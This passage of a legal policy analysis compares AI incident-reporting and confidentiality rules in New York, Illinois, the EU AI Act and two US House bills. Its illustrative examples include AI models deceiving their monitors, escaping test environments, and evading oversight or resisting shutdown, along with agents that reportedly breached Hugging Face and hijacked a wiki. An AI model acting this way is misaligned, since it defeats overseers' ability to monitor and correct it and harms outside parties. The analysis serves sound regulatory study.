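DIGIT has no other power to punish. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties over unreported incidents, misleading statements or violations of a safety framework. On paper, this separates receiving reports from enforcing the law about as well as California does. But under the act, DIGIT must also consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, "as appropriate." On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not limit how that unit may use what DIGIT sends it.

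New York's higher penalties for repeat violations give developers more reason to report incidents. In the earlier California example, a developer that had broken its framework saved money on average by not reporting an incident if the chance of discovery was below one half. In New York, breaking the framework could cost $1 million as a first violation, and failing to report could cost another $3 million if a court counted it as a later violation. Staying silent would then cost $4 million if discovered, against $1 million for reporting, so it would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below one quarter. For a developer with an earlier violation, the costs would be $6 million and $3 million, which brings the threshold back to one half.

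A report can also have consequences inside the department without being transferred to another agency. Suppose a developer reports that its model deceived the engineers monitoring it, and several New York banks use that model to detect fraud. The superintendent who oversees DIGIT also supervises those banks, whereas California's emergency office supervises no banks. The superintendent could press the banks to stop using the model. The public may want that, but losing the banks as a result of its own report could cost the developer far more than a $1 million penalty.

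### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not state a general effective date, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits start a year later. The incident-reporting section sets no later date, so it should apply once the act takes effect.

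Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to send each incident report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. New York had dropped almost the same arrangement in March. The Illinois attorney general helps design the reporting channel, must review every report, and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. Any penalties go into a fund that bears the attorney general's name. Because the attorney general receives the reports directly, no other official has to decide whether to pass them on for enforcement.

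Illinois copies California's list of other recipients and its instruction to "strongly consider" the risks. Its sharing clause leaves out reports from employees, which California's officials may pass on, so Illinois protects whistleblowers slightly better here. Summaries about internal use go to the emergency agency, and that clause doesn't mention them. But the need-to-know rule for reports on internal use binds the attorney general as well as the agency, which suggests that the drafters expected the attorney general's staff to see some of them.

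The act exempts five kinds of record from the state's Freedom of Information Act. They include employee reports made "under Section 30," but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. This error resembles New York's but could do more harm, because an employee could lose confidentiality if a court read the reference literally.

The audits will give officials much more information than a half-page incident report. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's transparency section, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. Since breaking the framework violates the act, officials could base a lawsuit on that part of the audit.

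The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a redacted copy and send one to the agency and the attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The act gives officials no express right to the full version. However, the records exemption covers unredacted audits and auditors' working papers in the state's possession, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena. The developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies, which would leave less to subpoena from the auditor.

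Because an outsider writes the audit, the state depends less on the developer's willingness to describe its own failures. But the developer still writes the framework that the auditor checks, and can reduce its legal risk by promising less in it.

### A regulator or an emergency agency

Developers may be less candid when they report to a regulator, which is a reason to keep reports away from one. A developer reporting to DIGIT has to consider how the attorney general might respond and also what rule DIGIT might write next. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a rule that formally applies to all of them may be aimed at one, most likely the one that described its failure in detail. American aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report to NASA, which has no power over their licences. California's emergency agency protects developers much less than NASA protects pilots,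 because it can forward their reports to the attorney general.

The reply is that a regulator can't regulate well without the information. Suppose models at three companies escape their test environments in one year through the same weakness in common software. An emergency agency can record the three incidents and perhaps warn other developers. DIGIT could also change what every developer has to report about its test environments. Without the reports, its staff would have to base rules on news stories and whatever the companies chose to tell them.

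Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* also argues that competition pushes companies to test less. If one company tests a model for six months and loses customers to a rival that tests for three, it will test for less time next time. Minimum standards would prevent this, but a regulator can only set them sensibly if it knows where current testing fails.

This is a good argument for letting officials use reports to write rules, but it does little to justify using them to seek penalties. New York could allow the first use and forbid the second more easily than Illinois, because it already gives rule-writing to DIGIT and lawsuits to the attorney general. New York's legislature would have to replace the sentence on sending reports to the attorney general with a firewall clause that has an exception for proving a report was late or false. Illinois would first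 have to take the incident reports away from its attorney general.

DIGIT could do part of this without the legislature. Its rulemaking power probably lets it set conditions on sharing and a schedule for deleting old reports, though it could repeal both as easily as it adopted them. Separating the people who read reports from the people who handle enforcement inside DIGIT would be harder with so few staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire only in September.

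Bank supervisors read confidential information from banks and also discipline them, so one agency can do both jobs. But supervisors can also examine a bank's books themselves, while the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no power to inspect a developer. DIGIT depends on what developers write, so the loss of candor is more serious than it is in banking.

A bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May would reduce this dependence (New York State Senate, 2026). Outside verifiers would check each large developer's compliance every year and identify any statements the developer had made to DIGIT or the attorney general that conflicted with their findings. Both offices could inspect the unredacted results on request. The bill would exempt the verifiers' reports from public-records requests but would not stop the attorney general from using them in court.

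## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two limits that the California, New York and Illinois laws lack. Article 78 requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Together, these limits are stronger on paper than anything in the three state laws. But developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can use those reports to fine them because the act has no firewall clause.

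A developer that reports to the AI Office is legally reporting to the European Commission. The act defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission also enforces competition law, supervises large online platforms and negotiates trade agreements, so it has several other reasons to be interested in the developer.

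### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, on national market surveillance authorities (which check products on sale), on the bodies that certify products, and on anyone else involved in applying the act. Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the text, which names five interests that they must protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
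- the effective implementation of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Only the protection of business information exists mainly to benefit the developer. The act also protects investigations and prosecutions, so an official who keeps a report secret while building a case against the company that filed it complies with paragraph 1.

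Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers under the act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Those powers include imposing fines, so the Commission may request information solely to prove an infringement, but it may not request test results to help trade negotiators. Authorities must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

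The deletion duty comes closest to limiting what officials may do with a report. It requires them to delete the data when "the purpose for which it was obtained" ends. That wording suggests that officials should keep to the original purpose, but it does not expressly forbid a second use before then. Suppose the AI Office keeps a report from 2026 to monitor a weakness in a model that stays on the market until 2029, and in 2027 a Commission official asks to read it for an unrelated matter. The developer could argue that the deletion duty implies a ban on this. This argument is stronger than the one based on the Legislature's findings in California, because the words are in a binding provision, but it is still only an inference.

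The European Commission may also need a report for a long time. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it has five years from the conduct in question to fine the developer of a general-purpose model. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, plus any time the Commission's decision spends before the EU's Court of Justice. If the Commission needs a 2026 report for a possible fine, it could keep the report until 2036 without breaking Article 78(2). Article 78 sets no schedule for reviewing old files and does not require officials to tell the developer when they have deleted one.

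Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission. The recipient must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. The sentence is poorly drafted, and this duty could be read to apply only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use a high-risk AI system and disclosure would endanger security. Under either reading, the recipient does not need the other authority's consent and does not have to consult the developer.

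The same paragraph gives much stronger protection to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk systems themselves. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Private developers have no similar protection, although it would suit some of their most sensitive files.

Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as any obligation to provide information under a member state's criminal law. A developer therefore cannot use Article 78 to refuse a valid demand from, for example, a German prosecutor.

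Finally, paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. They may do so where necessary, in line with international and trade agreements, and only with countries that have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. Bastians and Herbosch, in their article for LawAI, see this as a way for American regulators to learn of incidents that US state laws would miss. But because the required arrangements concern only secrecy, an American agency could keep a European report secret and still use it to decide whom to investigate. The Commission could negotiate a limit on such uses, but paragraph 5 does not require one.

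### Reports about models

The act distinguishes a general-purpose model, essentially the trained weights, from an AI system, the product built around it. Legislators first wrote the act for systems and added the rules on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Article 78(2) still refers to "the risk posed by AI systems," so the Commission might argue that the duties to limit data requests and delete data early don't cover information about models.

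This argument is weak. Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties of model developers, both apply the confidentiality obligations in Article 78 to information obtained under them, without limiting this to paragraph 1. Article 78 is headed "Confidentiality," and its deletion duty is in the same sentence as the duty to keep data secure, which weakens any reply by the Commission that deletion is not a confidentiality obligation. That sentence also applies to all "the data collected," without mentioning systems. Paragraph 2 also allows requests for data that authorities need to exercise their powers under the act, which include the Commission's powers over models.

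The Commission's own rules support the same conclusion. Regulation 2026/1755 applies paragraph 2, with the necessary adjustments, to the independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate general-purpose models. It would be strange if those experts had to delete what they learned about a model while the officials who appointed them could keep it indefinitely.

The act's preamble helps less. The European Commission's *Recital 167* extends confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the act and isn't restricted to systems. But it only repeats the kinds of interest listed in paragraph 1, and it doesn't mention strict necessity or deletion.

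Even if paragraph 2 covers models, it suits information the Commission requests better than it suits incident reports. When the Commission formally requests information from a model developer under Article 91, it has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The developer can then use that stated purpose to judge whether the Commission should have deleted its answer. An incident report has no such statement, because the developer files it under Article 55 without waiting for a request. The limit on requests also doesn't reduce what the developer must put in the report, except perhaps when officials ask for more detail.

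Somebody would therefore have to infer the purpose of an incident report. Bastians and Herbosch think reporting exists to help identify and reduce systemic risk and to close the gap between what developers and governments know. They also expect it to help regulators enforce the rules. On their account, imposing a fine is one of the purposes for which the Commission obtained the report.

### Which incidents developers must report

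Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk." The act presumes that this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay." The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate," to national authorities.

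A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition predates the rules on models, and lawyers disagree about whether it covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office.

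One difficulty is showing the required harm. Bastians and Herbosch think only harm to property is plausible among the four results that make an event a serious incident, and "property" in this part of the act seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does much the same. But neither document binds the courts, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, noted that the code left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

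The act also may not have applied to the models at all. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breach arose from an internal test of an unreleased model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

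Bastians and Herbosch also rely on Sol, though they admit the timing is awkward because OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. They argue that if Sol brought the incident within the act, OpenAI also had to report what the unreleased model did, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information. Their argument seems right for the July breach, but it would not help the AI Office if the next incident involved only unreleased models.

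OpenAI appears to have used this uncertainty. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret the duty narrowly. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed a filing but would not say when OpenAI made it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check which account is correct.

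Article 78 still protects a developer that reports without being sure it has to. Paragraph 1 covers everything that authorities learn in carrying out their tasks, whether or not the law required anyone to report it.

### What a report contains

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers may sign. Signatories' incident reports must cover much more than the four items in California's law. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a signatory's initial report covers seven matters: when the incident happened, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and the developer's recommendations to the authorities.

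| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer reports what it knows and records what is missing. It then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that. The final version must add a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed, and describe related patterns the developer noticed in its monitoring, such as near misses.

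These additions are the parts of the report most useful for preventing another incident and for proving a violation. Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's servers. In its final report, the developer explains that its isolation controls failed and adds that they had nearly failed twice that spring. The Commission can fine a model developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and the two near misses are evidence that the developer knew about the weakness and did not fix it.

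The European Commission will often be able to compare an incident report with the developer's safety framework and model report, which describe the safeguards the developer intended to use. It asks developers to submit all three documents under the same technical guidance. Developers must also keep incident records for at least five years, so the Commission can ask for the information again even after deleting its copy.

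### From report to fine

After reading a report, the AI Office can send the developer a formal request for more information under Article 91. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The office can also evaluate the model. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can equal or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

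The Commission can take all these steps before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, it can also order interim measures, which may include keeping the model off the market. These measures require only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the act. An incident report filed within five days could supply much of the evidence for that finding.

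To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. For a developer with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that turnover. If turnover were €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

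The Commission may use the incident report at every stage, including by quoting it in its findings. It therefore doesn't need to find the same facts elsewhere or show, as American prosecutors must under *Kastigar*, that its evidence has an independent source.

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has reached the stage of information requests. Constantin reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the act's scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. They also covered outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission could have based these questions on what the companies had published, but its officials were also free to consult OpenAI's report when writing them.

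### Who may use the Commission's file

Regulation 2026/1755 explicitly limits how people who receive documents from the Commission's file may use them, but this limit does not apply to the Commission itself. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

A developer that has received preliminary findings may ask to see the documents they mention, with business secrets redacted. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but may not show it to the developer. Anyone who obtains documents this way may use them only in the same proceedings, or in related court or administrative proceedings about the AI Act.

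The file may contain other companies' secrets. For example, a company whose servers were attacked might send its logs to the Commission, which then opens proceedings against the developer of the attacking models. The developer's outside lawyers can read the logs to prepare its defense but can't use them in a patent case against the attacked company. If the attacked company supplied the logs voluntarily, the regulation treats it as having agreed to this access.

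No similar clause restricts the Commission's own use of the file, although one has long applied in competition cases. The regulation denies the defense access to some material, such as the Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities, but this exclusion does not stop the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement."

The rules on confidential information also govern disclosure. The Commission may not generally reveal business secrets that it obtained for the proceedings, but it can require companies to mark what they consider secret and justify the claim. If a company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission believes an overriding interest justifies disclosing a secret, it must tell the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission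 can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before releasing the information, which gives the company a little time to go to court. The company gets no such warning when an official in another Commission department reads its report, because that does not count as disclosure under these rules.

### No admission, but no safe harbor

Under the Code of Practice, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission therefore can't argue that a developer conceded a violation simply by reporting, but it can still rely on the facts in the report. If the developer wrote that its agents escaped because an engineer had left a test server connected to the internet, the Commission can quote that sentence to argue that the developer was negligent.

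The code has no firewall clause, which would make the Commission prove the open connection from the server logs or the engineer's account. It also lacks the stronger protection of a safe harbor, which would prevent a fine for the open connection however the Commission proved it. act legal compares the code's approach to data breach reporting under EU privacy law, where a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, and is unsure whether even the no-admission principle will hold in practice.

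As an alternative to a full safe harbor like the one in aviation, Bastians and Herbosch propose the presumption of good faith described earlier for developers that report all their incidents. They base the idea on how the Commission already treats companies that sign the Code of Practice. It has promised them "increased trust" and has said it will focus on monitoring whether they follow the code. The AI Office could extend this treatment through guidance, without new legislation.

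Developers could rely on such guidance more than on a press statement, because EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published enforcement guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. But the guidance would not bind national prosecutors or people who sue the developer for damages. The AI Office would also struggle to tell which developers had reported everything. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident. A developer could report its well-known incidents, receive the benefit of the doubt, and withhold the rest.

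### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no changes to Article 78, but some surrounding provisions now allow information to be shared more widely or give officials more ways to use it.

Under the revised Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information and documents about certain high-risk AI systems through the market surveillance authorities. These bodies and authorities must also exchange information where they need it to enforce the AI Act or "the respective other Union legislation." So if a company gives a market surveillance authority documents about its hiring software, an equality body may use them to enforce discrimination law, though Article 78 still requires it to keep them confidential.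 The change expressly permits one kind of secondary use, but it does not send every report about a general-purpose model to equality bodies.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office its own procedure for fining the operators of the AI systems it supervises, with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. Fines for systems follow Article 99, which requires officials to consider whether the operator itself reported the infringement. Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, does not list self-reporting as a factor, although it does require the Commission to take account of commitments under a code of practice. A company that operates a chatbot built on its own model could therefore cite its report as a mitigating factor in a case about the chatbot, but would have to rely on the Commission's general discretion in a case about the model.

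Extending that item to Article 101 would be a small amendment. It would give developers a reason to report even without guidance, though it would not be a safe harbor, since the Commission could still impose a large fine.

### Does Article 78 protect secrecy too much?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on a University of Oxford law blog, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that Article 78 already lets companies hide behind trade secrets. Gauci writes that the provision permits disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary," while a company can often block or delay access merely by claiming confidentiality, so authorities must fight for material they need to do their job.

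The text doesn't support this reading. "Strictly necessary" limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. Gauci quotes the phrase correctly later in the same post. He also attributes to Article 78 the statement that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement," but that statement does not appear there. Nothing in the article gives a company the right to withhold a document from a regulator because it contains a trade secret. The duty of confidentiality applies to the regulator once it receives the document.

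Gauci has a point about delay, because a company could dispute whether a request is "strictly necessary" and the act doesn't define the term. He also relies on a February 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets when refusing to explain its methods. The court held that such claims must be balanced case by case and that the company could not decide the matter itself. But that case concerned an individual's right to an explanation under data protection law, and a regulator with a statutory power to demand documents is in a stronger position.

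The Commission's powers over general-purpose models make the obstruction that Gauci describes difficult. It can fine a developer that gives incomplete information and demand access to the weights. Regulation 2026/1755, which came a year after his post, also provides some of the procedures he said were missing, including deadlines for justifying claims of confidentiality and controlled access for outside experts. Those procedures don't apply to national authorities supervising high-risk systems, where his criticism may be fairer.

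He proposes that companies either justify their confidentiality claims within 30 days or give regulators the material in a secure environment. He also wants secure facilities where experts can examine algorithms. These measures would help regulators see more while reducing the risk of leaks, but they would not restrict what regulators could do with a company's secrets after examining them.

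## Bills in the US Congress

The EU's AI Act and the three state laws all let officials use a developer's incident report to fine it, but a bill in Congress would forbid this in the United States. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, developers would report dangerous behavior and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, and no government in the country could use the reports to regulate or punish them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Its ban on such use is probably the most complete yet in an AI bill, but an exception for national security and public safety would let officials do much of what it seems to prohibit.

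The Commerce Department has collected reports of this kind before. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, in Executive Order 14110 to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, security for model weights and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

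The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully disclose information that a company supplied under the act and asked the government to keep confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense. H.R. 9477 creates no such penalty for officials who leak a report. But the Defense Production Act restricts only disclosure, so it would not have stopped the department from using a company's test results to draft export controls on its models.

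### What developers would report

Under H.R. 9477, the Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers could pose significant risks. The bill sets no fixed size threshold. Developers covered by the regulations would have seven days to file a report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred.

Reportable events under the bill include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and credible attempts to steal its weights. Developers would also have to report certain capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons or to automate AI research, even if nobody had misused them. Near misses would count if only luck or somebody outside the company prevented serious harm. Since most of these events would be reportable even if nobody was injured, the bill would produce many more reports than California's law.

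The reports would also contain more, including a detailed description of the event and any suspected attackers, vulnerabilities and failed safeguards the developer knew of. The developer would have to supplement the report as it learned more and provide "such other information as the Secretary determines appropriate," which could mean customer names, test logs or the prompts that unlocked a dangerous capability. The bill directs the Secretary to describe the required information clearly and avoid undue burdens, but these instructions are more about reducing paperwork than limiting how much data the government collects.

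California requires little information from developers and leaves officials mostly free to use it. H.R. 9477 would require much more information and limit its use more tightly, so developers would depend much more on those limits.

### The firewall clause

Section 2(d) begins by requiring the Secretary to set up procedures to protect sensitive information. It also exempts the reports from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act and under state and local disclosure laws.

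Filing a report also doesn't waive any legal privilege. A developer could include its lawyers' analysis of an incident and still refuse to hand over that analysis in a later lawsuit.

The next provision is an evidentiary privilege. Nobody, whether an official or a private plaintiff, may obtain a report through discovery, offer it in evidence or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The privilege also covers drafts and messages, but only if the developer created them for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. An engineering team's own review of the incident would normally have other purposes, so a plaintiff could still demand it.

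The privilege protects only the developer. A prosecutor could use the report against an engineer whose mistake it describes, or against another company. Engineers would supply much of the content, and that risk could make them less frank even if their employer is protected.

A separate provision, the firewall itself, bars any federal, state or local government from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Its wording resembles a clause in the federal law on reporting cyberattacks. The firewall protects the information as well as the document, so an official could not get around it by copying the facts into a memo.

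The Secretary may share reports with other federal agencies, including police and intelligence agencies, and the same restrictions then bind the recipient. None of the three state laws has a rule like this.

Three exceptions follow:

- **Risk response.** The Secretary and other federal agencies may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
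- **Compliance.** Officials may use a report to check whether the developer met its reporting duties, and to enforce them.
- **Independent evidence.** Anyone can still be liable for the underlying conduct if information obtained independently of the report can establish that liability.

### Testing the clause on three uses

Suppose Company A reports that one of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into a hospital's servers because an engineer had left a connection open.

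If a federal regulator wanted to fine Company A for careless security, the firewall would bar the regulator from using Company A's report to bring the case, and the privilege would keep the report out of the proceedings. The Secretary could still fine Company A if the report was late or false.

The Secretary's power to check reports might offer a way around this. The Commerce Department could subpoena Company A's server logs to find out whether the company described the escape accurately, and might then pass the logs to the regulator. The department could argue that the firewall covers only information that a developer "submitted," not records that officials demanded. Company A could reply that it handed over the logs under the same section of the act, and that evidence gathered to check a report is hardly independent of it. Company A has the better argument, but the bill should settle the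 point.

The bill does much less to protect Company A if the Department of Defense reads the report and stops buying its models. A customer that stops buying isn't regulating the seller in the ordinary sense or bringing an enforcement action. The privilege might keep the report out of a formal debarment, which is an administrative proceeding against the company, but the department can usually decline to renew a contract without one.

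Company A would have a better case if the department demanded that the company change how it develops all its models, because that looks like regulation by contract. Even then, the department could invoke the risk-response exception, because a model that broke into a hospital might also break into a military network. The bill would therefore have given Anthropic little protection if the Department of Defense had cited an incident report when it excluded the company in March 2026.

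Finally, an agency orders Company A to stop offering the model abroad, for reasons of national security. H.R. 9477 doesn't itself give the agency this power, because the Secretary may issue orders only to enforce the reporting duties. But if the agency has the power under another law, such as one on export controls, the exception expressly lets it rely on the report. The agency doesn't have to make a written finding, show that the danger is serious or tell Company A that it used the report.

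If Company A then sued to overturn the order, the privilege would not keep the report out of evidence, because the privilege applies only to cases against the developer and this one would be against the government.

### Could the risk-response exception swallow the rule?

A determined regulator could try to use the exception for the fine as well, arguing that fines deter carelessness and so reduce risk to the public. Almost every reportable event concerns national security or public safety, so this reading would apply to almost every report. The firewall would then stop only cases about other matters, such as tax or competition.

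I expect a court to reject this reading. A separate provision of the bill preserves liability for the reported conduct where independent evidence can establish it. That provision would be nearly pointless if officials could base a penalty on the report itself by calling the penalty preventive.

A more natural reading allows protective measures and forbids penalties. Officials could warn other hospitals, require Company A to close the connection, or restrict the model until it was safe. They could probably also write an industry-wide rule on isolating test servers, since it would prevent a risk. The ban on regulation would then mainly cover rules with other aims, which seems sensible because a regulator that learns of a common weakness should be able to address it.

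As with California's proposed shutdown power, protective measures can hurt a company more than penalties do. Under H.R. 9477, Company A's report could lead to a three-month suspension of its main product but not to a fine, so the firewall would protect the company only from what may be the smaller harm.

Congress could narrow the exception while still letting officials act in an emergency. It could expressly exclude penalties, require a named official to explain in writing why a measure is necessary, and require the measure to end when the risk ends. It could also add a separate rule on contracts, requiring a department to at least identify a risk in the system it was buying.

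### Leads and independent evidence

The bill partly limits derivative use. On an ordinary reading, evidence that investigators found by following leads in a report was not "obtained independently of the report." Officials who use a report to decide whom to subpoena have also arguably used it to bring the resulting enforcement action.

But the bill does not specify who must prove independence, whereas under *Kastigar* the government must. Suppose the FBI receives Company A's report on 3 March, receives a complaint from the hospital on 5 March, and subpoenas the hospital's hosting provider on 10 March. The complaint gives the FBI an independent source, but Company A can't know whether the agents acted on the complaint or the report, and no provision requires agencies to record who read the report and when.

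Another difficulty is that prosecutors might read "can be established" as requiring them to show only that independent evidence was available, even if their investigators followed the report. Under that reading, the clause would give little protection whenever an incident left traces outside the company. Replacing "can be" with "is" and putting the burden of proof on the government would remove most of the doubt.

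### Does the firewall protect negligent developers?

If Company A admitted in its report that the same connection had nearly caused an escape twice that spring, neither the regulator nor the hospital could quote the admission in a case against the company. A company with good lawyers might also put its frankest analysis only in documents it prepares solely for the report.

Other evidence is still available. The hospital has its own logs, the engineers can testify, and their emails from the spring are open to discovery because they were not written to prepare the report.

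This reply is convincing for incidents with victims outside the company, who have the best claim to compensation. It is weaker for events that happen entirely inside a laboratory. If a model deceives its monitors for a week and only Company A knows, the report may be the only reason anyone outside would investigate. A firewall could then prevent any penalty for the failure that allowed the deception. But without a firewall, Company A could most easily decide not to report this kind of event.

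The bill's penalties would give companies a strong reason to file a report of some kind. The Secretary could impose up to $2 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If failing to report is a continuing violation, a developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $200 million. Penalties this large would make reporting cheaper than hiding an incident even without the firewall, so the case for the firewall is that it would make reports more candid. If it didn't, it would mostly benefit careless companies.

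### Congress, the states and old files

The firewall has weak points where information leaves the agencies. Within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, both minority leaders and six committee chairs. The deadline for supplemental reports is 30 days. If one party controls both chambers, eight of the ten leaders will belong to that party.

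The Secretary must inform these leaders of each report but need not give them a copy. Even so, a notice that Company A's model broke into a hospital would be enough for a hostile press conference. The rule that restrictions follow shared information applies to agencies, and the bill defines "agency" to exclude Congress. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would also protect a member who described the report on the House floor.

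H.R. 9477 leaves a larger gap by not preempting state reporting laws. Company A would still have to report qualifying incidents to California, New York and Illinois, and the firewall protects only information submitted under the federal act. The New York attorney general could not use the federal report but could sue based on the one Company A filed with DIGIT.

If New York approved the federal scheme as a substitute for its own, Company A could argue that the bill's restrictions covered the copy it had to send DIGIT, because they expressly apply to states.

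The bill also has no retention limit, so the department could indefinitely keep old reports and any "other information" that successive Secretaries had demanded. If a later Congress repealed the firewall, no provision would protect those files.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill with four cosponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It resembles the state laws more closely. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports within 72 hours and regular summaries of risks from internal use. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt.

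The July text has confidentiality rules but no general limit on how the government may use the information. The Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a "specific need to know." As in California, the bill doesn't specify which purposes create such a need. Its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the independent assessments required of the largest developers, so incident reports could be withheld only under the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

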